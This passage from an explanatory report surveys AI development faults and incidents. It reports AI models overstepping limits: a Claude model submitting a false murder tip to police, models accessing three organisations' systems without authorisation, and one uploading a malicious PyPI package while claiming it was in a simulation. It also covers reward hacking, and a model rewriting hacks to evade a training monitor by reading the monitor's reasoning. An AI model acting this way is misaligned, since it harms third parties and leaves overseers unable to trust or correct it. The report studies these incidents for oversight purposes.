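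The other check is a negative control. Engineers change the reasoning, leave the rest of the attempt alone, and score it again. The reward should stay the same, apart from any randomness in the scoring. Engineers can automate this test and run it on many thousands of attempts. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours of work, and building a fairly reliable process a couple of weeks. It acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It also made the estimate in hindsight, already knowing which error to look for.

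Anthropic had already conceded part of the argument in its risk report. The report says that the errors found while developing Mythos Preview do not pose significant safety risks at this level of capability, but reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought, so these incidents may not show how carefully Anthropic handles more central safeguards.

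OpenAI later reported a similar mistake, in which some model graders saw reasoning they were not meant to see. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found it by building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of attempts.

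OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect. Graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and a measure of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on that measure. Repeating the training gives stronger evidence than comparing successive models, because successive models may share the fault.

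Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining doubt is again about dilution. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The grader would then penalize 15 attempts in every million overall, which is far too few to change the average reward, but over a very long training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI told Redwood this was unlikely but could not share its reasons. After reading Redwood's comments on a draft, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

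### A false tip found after 72 days

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages was a police site with a tip form.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Their site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. This limited the harm, but it also meant no one at the department knew about the tip until Anthropic reported it.

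The model had not clearly broken its instructions either. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for violations of the written rules could have passed the transcript.

The case is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorts them into four kinds: running commands through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a data restriction, and using link shorteners to avoid a tool's limits. It describes the known effects as minimal. Some of the actions began with a fault in the test. Search Engine Journal reports that in one evaluation, a practice copy of a government form failed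 to load or the model closed it, and the model then filled in the real form.

Until someone discovered the tip, any count of Claude's unintended actions would have been too low, even though the transcript existed the whole time. An organisation that stores transcripts but searches only some of them will undercount such actions every month.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Before each run, a script inside the test environment could try to reach an outside server that the team controls. A successful connection would show that the environment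 is not offline.

Anthropic was most concerned about a case in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anyone who accepted this claim would have recorded a real attack as a harmless exercise.

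AFP reports that after the October review, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but models that used to look things up during a test may now score lower, so the company will need new baselines for those tests.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

This section covers only errors that someone found and a company chose to disclose. A company with 40 lasting faults and one with 8 could therefore each have 6 on the public record. Anthropic appears often here because it has published so much, which isn't evidence that it makes more mistakes than its competitors. An expert interviewed by Reuters and cited by Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed.

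The way people found these faults also affects which kinds are on record. Users complained about Claude because they remembered it working better. If misrouting had affected 0.8% of requests since Sonnet 4 came out, users would have had no earlier period to compare with, and complaints would not have spiked until the share rose. Constant offsets are therefore probably rarer in published cases than in real systems.

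A company can better estimate how common its faults are by planting known faults and counting how many its checks catch. If the checks catch 9 of 10 planted faults and 18 real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 18 / 0.9 = 20. This assumes real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

Anthropic ran part of such a test on the system that monitors its training. It used realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to treat them as a severe problem. In one example that it did not reliably catch, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. This kind of error inflates a score without leaving an obvious trace. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught to make them harder to detect. None fell below the threshold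 for a severe problem after one attempt, but about 40% did when the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning.
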